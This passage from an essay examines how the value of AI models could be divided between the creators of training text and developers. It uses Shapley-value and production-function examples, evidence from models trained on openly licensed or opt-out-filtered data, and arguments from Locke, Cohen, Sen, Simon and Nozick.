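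In the 2025 piece, Vincent added that no purely technical method can determine how large a group to test. Testing one book at a time assumes that authors act alone, while testing all human writing at once assumes perfect cooperation and credits creators with 100 percent of the model's performance. Vincent prefers something in between, such as the value of an industry or a group of firms, and thinks the right size depends on who can realistically organise.

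This makes sense in a negotiation, where the outcome depends on what each side could withhold, but it is less convincing as an account of who contributed what. If forum posters formed a union tomorrow, they would have more bargaining power, but their posts already in the training data would not have contributed any more to the model.

### An example with a million works

A simple example of diminishing returns shows how far a model's gain from one work can differ from its gain from all of them. Suppose that *n* equally good works produce a total value of √*n*. One work produces 1, a hundred produce 10 and a million produce 1,000. Later works add less because the model has already learned most of what they contain from earlier ones.

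If one of the million disappears, the value falls from 1,000 to √999,999, or about 999.9995. The loss is 0.0005. A developer could say of every single work that the model would be practically the same without it, and would be right each time. Yet these losses don't add up to the value of the whole collection:

| Works removed | Sum of their leave-one-out losses | Actual loss when all of them go |
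|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5.01 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 51 |
| 500,000 | 250 | 293 |
| 900,000 | 450 | 684 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The sums are accurate for small groups but not for large ones, because each leave-one-out score measures the loss when everyone else's work is still there. Adding all million scores gives only 500, half of the total. The gap is larger when returns diminish more steeply. If the value is *n* to the power *a*, the scores add up to a fraction *a* of the total, so an exponent of 0.1 would leave 90 percent of the value unaccounted for.

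The Shapley value deals with this by averaging what a work adds over early and late positions. The first work to join adds 1, the hundredth adds about 0.05 and the millionth adds 0.0005. Because the works are identical and the shares must add up to 1,000, each receives 0.001, which is twice its leave-one-out score but still tiny.

So a single work can add little or nothing to a model even if all the works together add a lot. A creator who threatens to withdraw alone therefore has little to bargain with, and an equal share would be small. But removing one chip from a data centre of 100,000 would also barely affect a model, and nobody concludes that the manufacturer should supply all 100,000 for free. A defender of free training can reply that a chip used in one data centre isn't available to another, while many developers can use a text and its author still has it. That is a reason to treat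 texts differently from chips, but it doesn't depend on how little each text contributes.

In many markets, prices follow marginal value. If the developer in this example paid each creator 0.0005, the amount their work added with all the rest in place, it would pay out 500 in total, or half the value, even though each work looks negligible by this measure.

### Adding the developer

So far, the example has divided the whole value among creators, as though no developer were needed. Suppose instead that there is no value without a developer, and that the value with a developer is again √*n*. This value should be what remains after paying for chips and electricity, since otherwise part of the developer's share would only repay its costs.

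The leave-one-out method fails here. All 1,000 would be lost without the developer, and the same amount would be lost without all the creators. If each side claimed the amount that would be lost without it, their claims would total 2,000.

For the Shapley value, imagine again that everyone joins in a random order. Works that join before the developer add nothing. If the developer joins when a fraction *t* of the works are already there, the total jumps from zero to 1,000 × √*t*, and the developer gets credit for the whole jump. With many small creators, *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of √*t* over that range is

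∫₀¹ √*t* d*t* = 2/3

The developer therefore gets about 667, and all the creators together get 333, or 0.00033 each. That is less than the creators would get if the developer paid them their leave-one-out scores. The developer gets the larger share because there would be no value without it, whereas a creator who joins late adds little because others have already supplied most of what the model needed.

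Competition changes the result. Suppose there are two developers, either of whom could do the job, and the second to join adds nothing. The first of the two tends to join earlier than a lone developer would, when fewer works are available. Its average credit is

∫₀¹ 2(1 − *t*)√*t* d*t* = 8/15

That is about 53 percent for the two developers together, or 27 percent each, and it leaves 47 percent for creators. The following table gives the results for these cases and three others, using the same rule and the same square root:

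| Parties | Developers together | Creators together | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, many separate creators | 67% | 33% | |
| One developer, all creators acting as a single party | 50% | 50% | |
| Two interchangeable developers, many separate creators | 53% | 47% | |
| Ten interchangeable developers, many separate creators | 27% | 73% | |
| One developer and one irreplaceable chip maker, many separate creators | 40% | 20% | 40% |

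The works and their total value are the same in every row, but creators' combined share ranges from 20 to 73 percent, depending on who else counts as a party and how easily somebody could replace them. Acting as a single party raises the creators' share from a third to a half, which supports Vincent's point about organising. In the last row, adding the chip maker to the list cuts the creators' share from 33 percent to 20. This makes it difficult to use the rule to settle what is fair, because the rule doesn't determine who belongs on the list.

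None of these cases gives the 95 to 5 split in the "last 5%" argument. With a single indispensable developer and value equal to *n* to the power *a*, the developer's share is 1/(1 + *a*). That share is 5 percent only if *a* is 19, which would mean that doubling the number of works makes the model more than 500,000 times as valuable. Under diminishing returns, the developer gets at least half.

Enough competition among developers could produce the 95/5 split. If value follows the square root, the developers' combined share falls to 5 percent once about 314 developers are equally able to do the job. The creators would then receive 95 percent because developers were easy to replace, not because creators supplied 95 percent of the inputs.

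## What developers pay for, and models built without unlicensed work

Developers now pay for a growing part of what goes into their models, including work by lawyers, doctors and programmers. If the paid work accounted for most of a model's ability, the claim that unpaid creators supplied nearly everything would be out of date. Developers' spending provides some evidence about this, and experiments provide more, because researchers have trained models without the work whose use is disputed and measured how well they performed.

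### What developers buy

Computing is AI developers' largest expense. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Developers also pay research staff to design the network, choose the mixture of data and decide which experiments to run.

Developers also pay outside experts to write and grade answers for post-training. A lawyer might also write a task with a scoring guide that a program can use to grade thousands of attempts.

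Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are practice versions of a workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program filled with invented invoices. The model attempts a task there many times, and a checker scores each attempt. Mercor recruits experts for developers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor bought a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications as environments of this kind.

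Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Kandpal and Raffel priced the writing of web text at $3.85 an hour, less than a hundredth of that rate.

Spending on experts is growing quickly. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises reporting by the news site The Information on Mercor's finances. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier. About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that develop general-purpose models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. Handshake, a competitor, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

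These sums are still small next to the cost of computing. Model developers together paid Mercor about $560 million, which is 6 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on computing over the same six months. The experts' hours are also few compared with the hours that went into the free text. If Mercor's experts received about $410 million and averaged $100 an hour, which is only a guess, they worked about 4 million hours. Writing the hypothetical corpus described earlier would take 12.5 billion hours, some 3,000 times as many. Including the experts who work for Mercor's several competitors would still leave the total far short of that.

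Figures for post-training as a whole are harder to find, because it also uses a lot of computing. The breakdown of Anthropic's computing bill given earlier separates research and development from serving customers, but research and development includes both pretraining and post-training.

Computing is developers' main expense for synthetic data, and the data's human origins are hard to trace. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers tried to keep track. They used leading commercial models such as Claude and GPT to write the user's side of practice conversations, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, to write the replies that the new model would learn from. When they audited one version, they still found two places where text from the commercial models had entered the fine-tuning data. The open-weight models were presumably trained on web text too,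 so following the rule perfectly would not have removed the web's writers from the process.

### Gains from post-training

A small amount of paid expert work can improve a model substantially. *The Market for Making AI Better* (Duffy, 2026) describes a small model trained on fewer than 2,000 examples from lawyers, bankers and consultants. On corporate legal work, it beat all but the best of the leading models at a fraction of the price. Duffy sells training data and has a reason to advertise such results, but they are consistent with what developers spend. Developers probably wouldn't pay a lawyer $400 an hour if a few more web pages worked as well.

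However, the legal model started from a pretrained open-source model. At 1,000 words each, the examples would total 2 million words, or about 25 novels, which is far too little text to teach English to a network that starts from random weights.

Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the training program has something to reward. A network with random weights picks tokens more or less at random. With a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁸, so it would practically never earn a reward.

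People who credit post-training and people who credit pretraining can therefore both be right. A model might score 40 after pretraining and 60 after post-training. If its developer then improves the post-training and the same pretrained model reaches 70, post-training accounts for all of the latest 10-point gain but only 30 of the 70 points. It also could not have added those 30 points without the pretraining.

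The latest gain probably affects what customers pay more than earlier gains do. Every developer has roughly the same web text, so customers pay extra only for what a developer's rivals lack. This makes post-training look like the main source of value, although nobody would buy a model that had never learned from the web text.

The outside experts who write some of the post-training material are creators too, but unlike most forum posters they agreed to a price.

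### Models trained on openly licensed text

A model may need pretraining without needing text that developers took without permission. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested this with a collection of public-domain text, which copyright does not cover, and openly licensed text, which anyone may use for any purpose. (Raffel, who worked on the cost estimate with Kandpal, was also part of this team.)

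The Common Pile contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, code, Wikipedia, books published before 1929 and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The team trained two models on it, both called Comma and each with 7 billion weights, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. They also included Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, to show what much more training achieves.

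The table gives some of the scores. MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and HumanEval contains short programming problems. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how an everyday scene continues, and PIQA tests practical knowledge of physical objects.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HumanEval | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 62.6 | 70.8 |
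| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 26.1 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 43.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

On average, the Comma models did about as well as others with the same budget. Two coding tests on which Comma was strong raise its average a little. Without those tests, the first Comma model averages 58.9 and LLaMA 59.9. Comma was furthest behind on HellaSwag, where it scored almost 14 points less than LLaMA. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking HellaSwag scores to text about hobbies and sports, tutorials and personal blogs, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

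The team also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the data, training identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The filtered Common Pile averaged 40.8, compared with 43.7 for FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. The gap was again largest on HellaSwag, where the scores were 39.9 and 48.2. Common Corpus, another open collection, averaged 37.6. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Corpus has 2 trillion tokens in many languages, so tests in English probably undervalue it.

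Open text is therefore enough to match small models from 2023 and early 2024, but it is much less certain that it is enough for a leading model of 2026. The Common Pile has about 460 billion tokens after filtering. The team used many of its sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens, and some as many as 16 times for the 2-trillion-token model, but repetition brings diminishing returns. OpenAI and Anthropic report using more than 10 trillion tokens, over 20 times as many as the filtered Common Pile contains.

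The successors to these models have been modest so far. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion weights and was trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. It did better than other openly trained models of its size, but worse than the larger Comma models and models trained on unlicensed text. *The German Commons* (2025) adds 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. The supply of openly licensed text is also growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from after 2019.

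Comma is evidence that developers don't have to use work without permission, at least for small models. It doesn't show that creators contribute little, because creators wrote the open text too. Volunteers' answers on Stack Exchange make up 13 percent of Comma's main training mixture, and Wikipedia and its sister sites make up nearly 9 percent.

These people gave permission, often on conditions. The common CC BY licence requires credit, and CC BY-SA also requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. Such licences typically extend to formats "whether now known or hereafter devised", but Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chose one may not have had AI training in mind. Crediting the right authors in a chatbot's answer is much harder than listing them all in a dataset, because data attribution is still unreliable.

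### Removing sites that opt out

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore the request. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer would lose by obeying. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the collection by 8 percent. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered one. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

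Training on the full collection gave an average score of 42.5 on ten general tests, and training on the reduced one gave 42.8. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6. The losses were clearer on facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead a model.

They also found a gap in medicine, mainly after longer training. They took a model that had already learned from 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, once with the blocked medical sites and once without. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9.

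The general result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were too small for some of the tests to detect a loss. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, and both models scored between 20 and 21 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The reduced collection's lead also comes entirely from one test, Winogrande. On the other nine, the full collection is ahead by 0.3 points on average. Fan and colleagues say the effect on larger models is an open question.

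Removing a site also doesn't remove all copies of its articles. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents shared a long identical passage with the *New York Times* website. In the reduced collection, 0.267 percent still did, about three-quarters as many, and many of these matches were reprints on other sites. So the experiment shows that a developer loses little by skipping a newspaper's website, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of doing without the newspaper's reporting altogether.

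Owners of the more useful sites are more likely to opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites researchers who found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to three training collections, but on only 3.4 percent of a random sample of sites. It also cites a count in which 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeyed these requests would therefore have a less reliable selection of news.

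Some developers do obey site owners' objections. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model whose developers even removed pages that crawlers had collected before the site's owner objected. They lost more text in English than in other languages.

### What a group of creators could charge

A developer has no commercial reason to pay a group of creators more than it would lose by doing without their work. If Fan and colleagues' results hold for larger models, news publishers can't charge much for pretraining, though they may still be able to charge for letting a chatbot fetch today's articles. Medical publishers could ask for more. The Comma results suggest developers would particularly miss everyday writing about hobbies and practical matters, but the many people who write it have no organisation to bargain for them.

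Developers can't use the same result both to refuse payment and to justify ignoring an opt-out. If a model does nearly as well without a group's work, the developer can leave that work out with little loss when the group objects. If the model does much worse, the developer can no longer claim not to need the work, and the group has something valuable to sell. A developer can reply that it could respect any one group's objection but not everybody's at once, but it would then be conceding that the groups together supply something it needs.

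One group's work also sells for less when other people give similar work away. A news archive adds little partly because other websites repeat the news, and a developer can turn down a textbook publisher more easily if volunteers have written open textbooks on the same subjects. Those volunteers usually wanted to help students, but their work also lowers the price other authors can charge AI companies.

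## Can value made by many people be divided into shares?

Steps 2 and 3 assume that the writing produced one fraction of a model's value, the developer produced another, and each side has a claim to what it produced. Some products can be divided this way. If two people fill separate baskets with apples and sell them together, each can point to their own apples. A model is harder to divide because the text and the developer's chips and training work produce a model only in combination. Philosophers and economists have argued about such products for more than three centuries, at first using farmland as the example.

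### Locke's nine-tenths

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke tries to explain how anyone could come to own part of a world that God had given to everybody in common. He answers that people acquire things by working on them, and adds that the work accounts for most of their value. In section 40, he compares an acre planted with wheat or tobacco with an acre left wild. He credits labour with nine-tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, calls this "a very modest Computation", and then raises the figure to ninety-nine hundredths for most of them.

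Either side could use Locke's figures. A developer could say that the text was like wild land and training was the labour, so 99 percent belongs to the developer. Creators could cite section 43, where Locke counts the work behind a loaf of bread, including that of the ploughman, the reaper and the baker, and of the people who broke in the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough. By that standard, writing and making chips are both labour too. But Locke was separating the contribution of labour from that of nature. He gives no method for dividing the loaf between the ploughman and the baker, and the dispute over AI is about how to divide value among people who all contributed labour.

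His figures come from a comparison of yields. Cultivated land, he says, produces at least ten times as much as equally good land lying waste, and probably nearer a hundred times. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to this method in *Marx and Locke on land and labour* (1986), later a chapter of a book. Lucero-Montaño, in *G. A. Cohen*, reviews the chapter and gives the formula that Cohen called the subtraction criterion:

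labour's share = (yield with labour − yield without labour) / yield with labour

If a cultivated acre yields 100 bushels and a wild one yields 10, labour's share is the extra 90 bushels, or 90 percent. If the wild acre yields only 1, labour's share is 99 percent.

In Cohen's counterexample, a patch of land yields 10 gallons of water a year before anyone digs a well there, and 1,000 after an hour's digging. Under the formula, the digging produced 99 percent of the water and the land produced 1 percent. But the same hour of digging on dry ground would have produced no water. So although the digging made the land yield a hundred times as much, it doesn't follow that the digging produced 99 percent of the water.

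The formula can also give contradictory results. Suppose a field grows nothing unless somebody works it. The formula then assigns 100 percent of the crop to labour and none to the land. But the same labour on barren ground would also grow nothing, so the formula also assigns 100 percent to the land and none to labour. Similarly, an AI model couldn't exist without any text or without any computing. When a product needs several inputs at once, the loss from removing one of them doesn't measure that input's share.

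Another measure of the land's share is the rent people pay for it. *John Locke and the Share of Land* values 1.9 billion acres of the United States at a farm rent of $140 an acre, or $266 billion a year. That was about 1.7 percent of national income in 2012, close to Locke's 1 percent. But losing all its land would reduce the country's income by far more than 1.7 percent. The rent is low because farmland is plentiful and one acre is a good substitute for another. The price of training text may be low for the same reason.

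Mossoff (2012), in *Saving Locke from Marx*, argues that Cohen and others misread Locke's theory of property as a theory about physical labour creating proportionate economic value. If Mossoff is right, Cohen's objection does not apply to Locke. It would still apply to the "last 5%" argument, which is about proportions, but proponents of that argument could no longer cite Locke as a precursor.

Cohen also objected that even if labour did produce the whole crop, a landowner would not be entitled to all of it, because other people may have had no land to work on, or only worse land. Similarly, few companies can spend billions of dollars on computing. Even if training accounted for all of a model's value, it would not follow that the firms able to do it may keep everything.

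### Data and computing in one formula

A small example shows how a lopsided split of costs can go with an even split of value. Let output be the square root of data times the square root of computing:

*Y* = √*D* × √*C*

If a model uses 95 units of data and 5 of computing, and every unit costs the same to produce, creators have borne 95 percent of the cost, as in the slogan. Output is √(95 × 5), or about 21.8.

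Economists often assume that under competition each input earns its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit. Here that is about 0.115 for data and 2.18 for computing. At those rates, the 95 units of data earn 10.9 in total and so do the 5 units of computing, so each side receives exactly half of the output.

The formula splits the value 50 to 50, even though the costs split 95 to 5. The shares depend only on how strongly output responds to each input, and doubling either data or computing raises output by the same 41 percent. With 99 units of data and 1 of computing, each side would still get half, because data would be even more plentiful and each unit of it would add even less.

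For a 95 to 5 split of value, the formula would have to be *D* to the power 0.95 times *C* to the power 0.05. Doubling the data would then raise output by 93 percent, while doubling the computing would raise it by less than 4 percent. Developers are tripling and quadrupling their spending on computing every year, so they evidently expect it to raise output by more than that.

The example also casts doubt on the cost split. A developer that had 100 units of money and had to pay the same price for data and computing would buy 50 units of each. Its output would be 50, more than twice what it would get from 95 units of data and 5 of computing. Developers use so much more data than computing partly because most of the data cost them nothing. The creators' share of the cost is therefore large partly because they were not paid, and it would shrink if developers had to pay them.

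None of this shows that the real split is even. The square roots are an assumption, and other formulas give different splits for the same 95 and 5 units.

| Formula for output | Output | Left without data | Left without computing | Data's marginal product × 95 | Computing's marginal product × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* + *C* | 100 | 5 | 95 | 95% of output | 5% of output |
| √*D* × √*C* | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
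| *D* × *C* | 475 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows the apple baskets, where each input produces its own part of the output whether or not the other is there, and every way of measuring gives 95 to 5. Step 2 is correct for products like this. Parts of an AI service may come close, such as a search tool that fetches a newspaper article and displays a paragraph of it, but training is more like the lower rows.

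### When the payments add up to too much

In the bottom row, the two payments add up to 950, but there is only 475 to share. Payments exceed the total whenever there are increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles the output. With *D* × *C*, doubling both inputs multiplies output by four. Measured by marginal product, each side accounts for the whole output, so there isn't enough to pay both in full.

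Increasing returns are likely in AI because text is non-rival. Suppose that ten developers each have 5 units of computing and all train on the same 95 units of text. If they don't take customers from one another, each produces 21.8 units of output, for a total of 218. Each additional developer would add 21.8, so the marginal products of the ten developers add up to 218, the entire output. But an extra unit of text improves all ten models, so the marginal products of the 95 units of text add up to another 109. The marginal products of developers and text together equal 150 percent of the output.

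Somebody has to receive less than their marginal product, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one side over the other. At present the writers mostly receive less, because developers have to pay for chips but could get the text without paying.

### Sen on marginal product and desert

Even if the payments did add up, the claim that each side had received what it made, and therefore what it deserved, would be open to dispute. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked this idea in "Just Deserts", his 1982 review in The New York Review of Books of a book by the development economist Peter Bauer.

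Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) reprints the main passage. Sen criticized the "personal production view", on which people are entitled to what they have personally produced. He accepted that marginal product helps in deciding where to put extra resources, but denied that it shows how much of the total each resource produced. He wrote that the view confuses "the marginal impact with total contribution".

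The square-root example fits Sen's point. A developer who can afford one more unit of either computing or data should buy computing, because it adds 19 times as much. But this doesn't show that each existing unit of computing produced 19 times as much of the model as a unit of data did, since neither produced anything without the other.

Sen also pointed out that incomes change with prices, even when people go on doing the same work. An Indian barber, for example, may cut hair at least as well as a British barber but earns far less. Similarly, a forum answer written in 2012 had no value to a chatbot company then but may have some now, although its author hasn't changed a word. If a price war halved chatbot subscription fees, the same answer would bring in half as much. It is hard to believe that what the author deserves rises and falls with these events. Developers' revenue depends on them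 too, so this is not an argument for letting developers keep it.

Sen also objected that the personal production view treats owning productive resources as being productive. A company that buys a newspaper's archive collects the archive's marginal product without having written any of the articles. In the example, half the output goes to whoever owns the computers.

One reply is that paying people their marginal product requires no theory about who made what. If one person in a large enterprise is paid exactly what they add, everyone else has as much as they would have had without that person, so nobody has grounds to complain. This is a sensible defence of one employee's wage, but it fails for whole groups that need each other, because the creators together and the developer could each use it to claim the entire output.

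### Inherited knowledge

Both sides of the dispute used a great deal that neither made. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, thought nearly all income depends in the same way on things the earner did not make. Comparing rich countries with poor ones, he judged that social capital, mainly stored knowledge and the skills of organising and governing, produces at least 90 percent of income in a country like the United States. He concluded that one could argue on moral grounds for a flat income tax of 90 percent, to return the wealth to "its real owners".

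Simon then settled for a 70 percent income tax. By his estimate, about half of the revenue would pay for all government programmes and the rest would give every inhabitant $8,000 a year. People would keep 30 percent of their incomes, roughly three times the share he guessed they had earned.

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly made a similar case in their book *Unjust Deserts*, which they summarise in the Dollars & Sense article *The Undeserving Rich*. They write that someone working today produces perhaps 15 times as much as someone who worked equally hard for the same hours in 1870, mostly because of knowledge that earlier generations left behind. They cite the economist William Baumol's calculation that innovation since 1870 contributed nearly 90 percent of current national output. They also cite Robert Solow's 1957 finding that technical change, broadly defined, explained nearly 90 percent of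 the growth in American productivity between 1909 and 1949.

Solow's figure is a share of growth, not of income, so it doesn't show how much of anybody's pay is unearned. The others look like Locke's subtraction with knowledge in place of labour. This method subtracts what people could produce without the inheritance from today's output, and credits the inheritance with the rest. If output per person is 15 times what it was, the inheritance gets 14/15, or 93 percent. Cohen's objection applies again, because the inherited knowledge would produce nothing without anyone working today, so one could equally credit today's workers with 100 percent. Simon's figure is a guess, and so is another he gave elsewhere, which Alperovitz and Daly quote, that people might claim to have earned as much as a fifth of their income.

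The argument works without the numbers. Alperovitz and Daly point out that inventors often arrive at the same idea almost together. Elisha Gray and Antonio Meucci came up with the telephone at about the same time as Alexander Graham Bell or earlier, and Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus in the 1670s. Without Bell, people would have had telephones at nearly the same time. Several companies have likewise built similar chatbots within months of one another, which suggests that no single developer made much difference to whether chatbots exist.

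The philosopher Edwin Hettinger applied this reasoning to authors and inventors in "Justifying Intellectual Property" (1989). He argued that someone who produces something of great value by making a small change to what others handed down should not collect its full market value, just as the last person needed to lift a car should not get full credit for lifting it. Most of the earlier contributors are dead, but Hettinger didn't think the last one should therefore get everything. He thought the share of the market value a worker should receive was a matter of social policy and could not be settled by appealing to a right to the fruits of one's labour.

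A developer closely resembles the last person at the car, but so does a novelist, who didn't invent English, the detective story or the unreliable narrator. A forum answer may pass on what its author read in a manual, and a reporter's article depends on what other people said. If using earlier work without paying for it weakens the developer's claim to the whole return, it also weakens each creator's claim.

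Suppose, taking the figures at face value, that inherited knowledge accounts for 90 percent of the value and that creators and the developer divide the rest 95 to 5. The public would get 90 percent of the total, the creators 9.5 percent and the developer 0.5 percent. The creators would still get 19 times as much as the developer, but the largest share would go to the public, which includes people who have never put any writing online.

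Simon's payment to every inhabitant has this result. Van Parijs, a philosopher who campaigns for a basic income, used Simon's idea of shared ownership to justify one. Shared ownership would be a better justification than any argument about training data for Amodei's proposal to spread the wealth later. But a basic income would not pay creators for their creative work.

This argument is also not specific to AI. A bakery uses inherited knowledge too, from the domestication of wheat to the design of the oven, and Simon's tax would fall on the baker and the novelist as well as on OpenAI. But AI developers, unlike bakers, copied the works of particular people, many of them alive, and an argument about humanity's common inheritance doesn't account for that. It is also unclear who "everybody" is. Simon limited his proposal to a single nation, while the training text comes from all over the world.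 An American tax that paid a dividend to Americans would give nothing to a programmer in Lagos whose code was used in training.

Sternberg (2010) rejects the argument altogether. *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice* argues that Alperovitz and Daly's redistributive conclusion doesn't follow from their account of innovation and that they misapply the concept of justice. Calling inherited knowledge a "gift of the past" also creates a difficulty for Alperovitz and Daly, because people don't usually have to pay for gifts. They could answer that the gift was made to everyone, not just to the few who profit most from it.

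The Acton Institute (2007), a think tank that favours free markets, replied to Hettinger that all the earlier contributors to a product could in principle get their due through voluntary sales. On this view, nobody needs to calculate shares, because each contributor agreed to a price along the way. That may fairly describe how a publisher pays a printer, but it doesn't fit most training data, because there was no sale.

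### Nozick on history instead of shares

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought it was a mistake to look for shares at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he takes up Locke's idea that people come to own a thing by mixing their labour with it. He asks whether, if he poured a can of tomato juice into the sea and it spread evenly through the water, he would own the sea or would just have wasted his juice.

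A short story among 10 trillion tokens is a lot like the tomato juice that Nozick imagines pouring into the sea. The trace it leaves in the weights doesn't give its author a plausible claim to the whole model, nor does a developer come to own the text by mixing engineering with it. Nozick considers whether people should instead own only the value their labour adds, but remarks that nobody had yet devised a workable scheme for this.

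The examples differ in one important way, however, because Nozick poured out his own juice. If somebody else had taken the can from his kitchen and emptied it into the sea, Nozick still wouldn't own the sea, but he would have grounds to complain that his can was taken.

Nozick's own theory allows for that complaint. In *Distributive Justice* (1974), a chapter of the same book, he argues that people are entitled to what they hold only if they acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or received it by sale or gift from someone entitled to it. People who break these rules may have to put the injustice right. He rejects "to each according to his marginal product" because it requires people's holdings to follow a pattern, whatever they have freely agreed to.

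Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with a fair share of money, and a million people choose to buy tickets to see Chamberlain play, with 25 cents of each ticket's price going to him. He ends the season with $250,000. Nozick thinks Chamberlain is entitled to it, and nobody has to work out how much of each win was due to him rather than his teammates.

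Developers can use this argument only if they acquired everything they used fairly. Their customers also pay willingly, so a developer that meets this condition may keep the money even if its contribution was small. Nozick observes that a thief isn't entitled to stolen goods just because the victims could have given them away. Similarly, that many authors might have agreed to a licence does not show that they gave one. Whether copying a published text without asking is wrong is a separate dispute, and Nozick's theory can't determine what developers owe until it is settled.

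Parts of the theory favour developers. Nozick requires that taking something unowned not leave others worse off by ending their freedom to use it. Copying a text easily passes that test. He also says that losses from competition don't count, so a person does no wrong by gathering materials, making what someone else already sells and entering the market. This condition would not help an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator.

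But the condition applies to things that had no owner, and an illustrator's pictures did have one. Nozick is also fairly sympathetic to inventors, since a patent doesn't deprive other people of something that would have existed anyway. He suggests limiting patents in time, because somebody else would probably have made the invention later. That reason is weaker for novels, since nobody else was going to write *Beloved*.

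### Versions of step 3 that survive

Under step 3, anyone who made a share of the value has a claim to a similar share of the return. This works for apple baskets. For a product that needs all its inputs, there is no share for the claim to match. People can still choose a rule for dividing the money, such as the Shapley value or the rules courts use to divide an infringer's profits, but they have to defend the rule as fair rather than as a measurement of what each person made.

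One defensible rule is to split the value the way the two sides would have if they had bargained as equals. In the square-root example, neither side has anything without the other, so an even split of 10.9 each seems reasonable. An even split would be just as reasonable if output depended far more on data than on computing, because each side would still need the other equally.

Each side's share depends on what it could get without a deal. Suppose the developer could produce 15 with openly licensed text alone. A deal with the other creators then adds only 6.8, and splitting that gain equally gives those creators 3.4, or about 16 percent of the total. If the model would also cost them 2 in lost sales, they would need 2 to break even. Splitting the remaining 4.8 equally brings them to 4.4, or about 20 percent.

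This version fits the idea that the creators should have had a say, and it explains why both their losses and the developer's substitutes matter. Its weakness is that the bargain is imaginary, so it doesn't bind anyone the way a real agreement does. Somebody also has to decide whether the creators bargain as one group or as millions of individuals, and that choice greatly changes the result.

Effort is easier to divide than value. A novelist who spent three years on a book put in that time whether or not the book improves a model, so it can be counted even though many people produced the model's value together. On Kandpal and Raffel's assumptions, the hypothetical corpus took 12.5 billion hours to write. If a developer divided $10 billion equally across those hours, the writers would receive 80 cents an hour.

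However, effort alone seems a poor reason for a particular company to pay. Many people put great effort into their diaries, and nobody owes them money for it. Nozick adds a puzzle about people who make things without effort, like the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine* who leave a trail of flowers wherever they walk. If claims depend on effort, a poet who writes a great poem in ten minutes has a smaller claim than a bad poet who struggles for a month. A claim against a developer also depends on whether the developer used the work, so it can't rest on effort alone.

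The most modest version of the argument is that creators should get some payment for the use of their work, without any calculation of shares. People pay for most things this way. A photographer who licenses a picture for a car advertisement charges a fee, and doesn't have to prove what fraction of the car sales came from the picture. The fee might depend on the price of similar licences, the creator's losses or a rate set by law.

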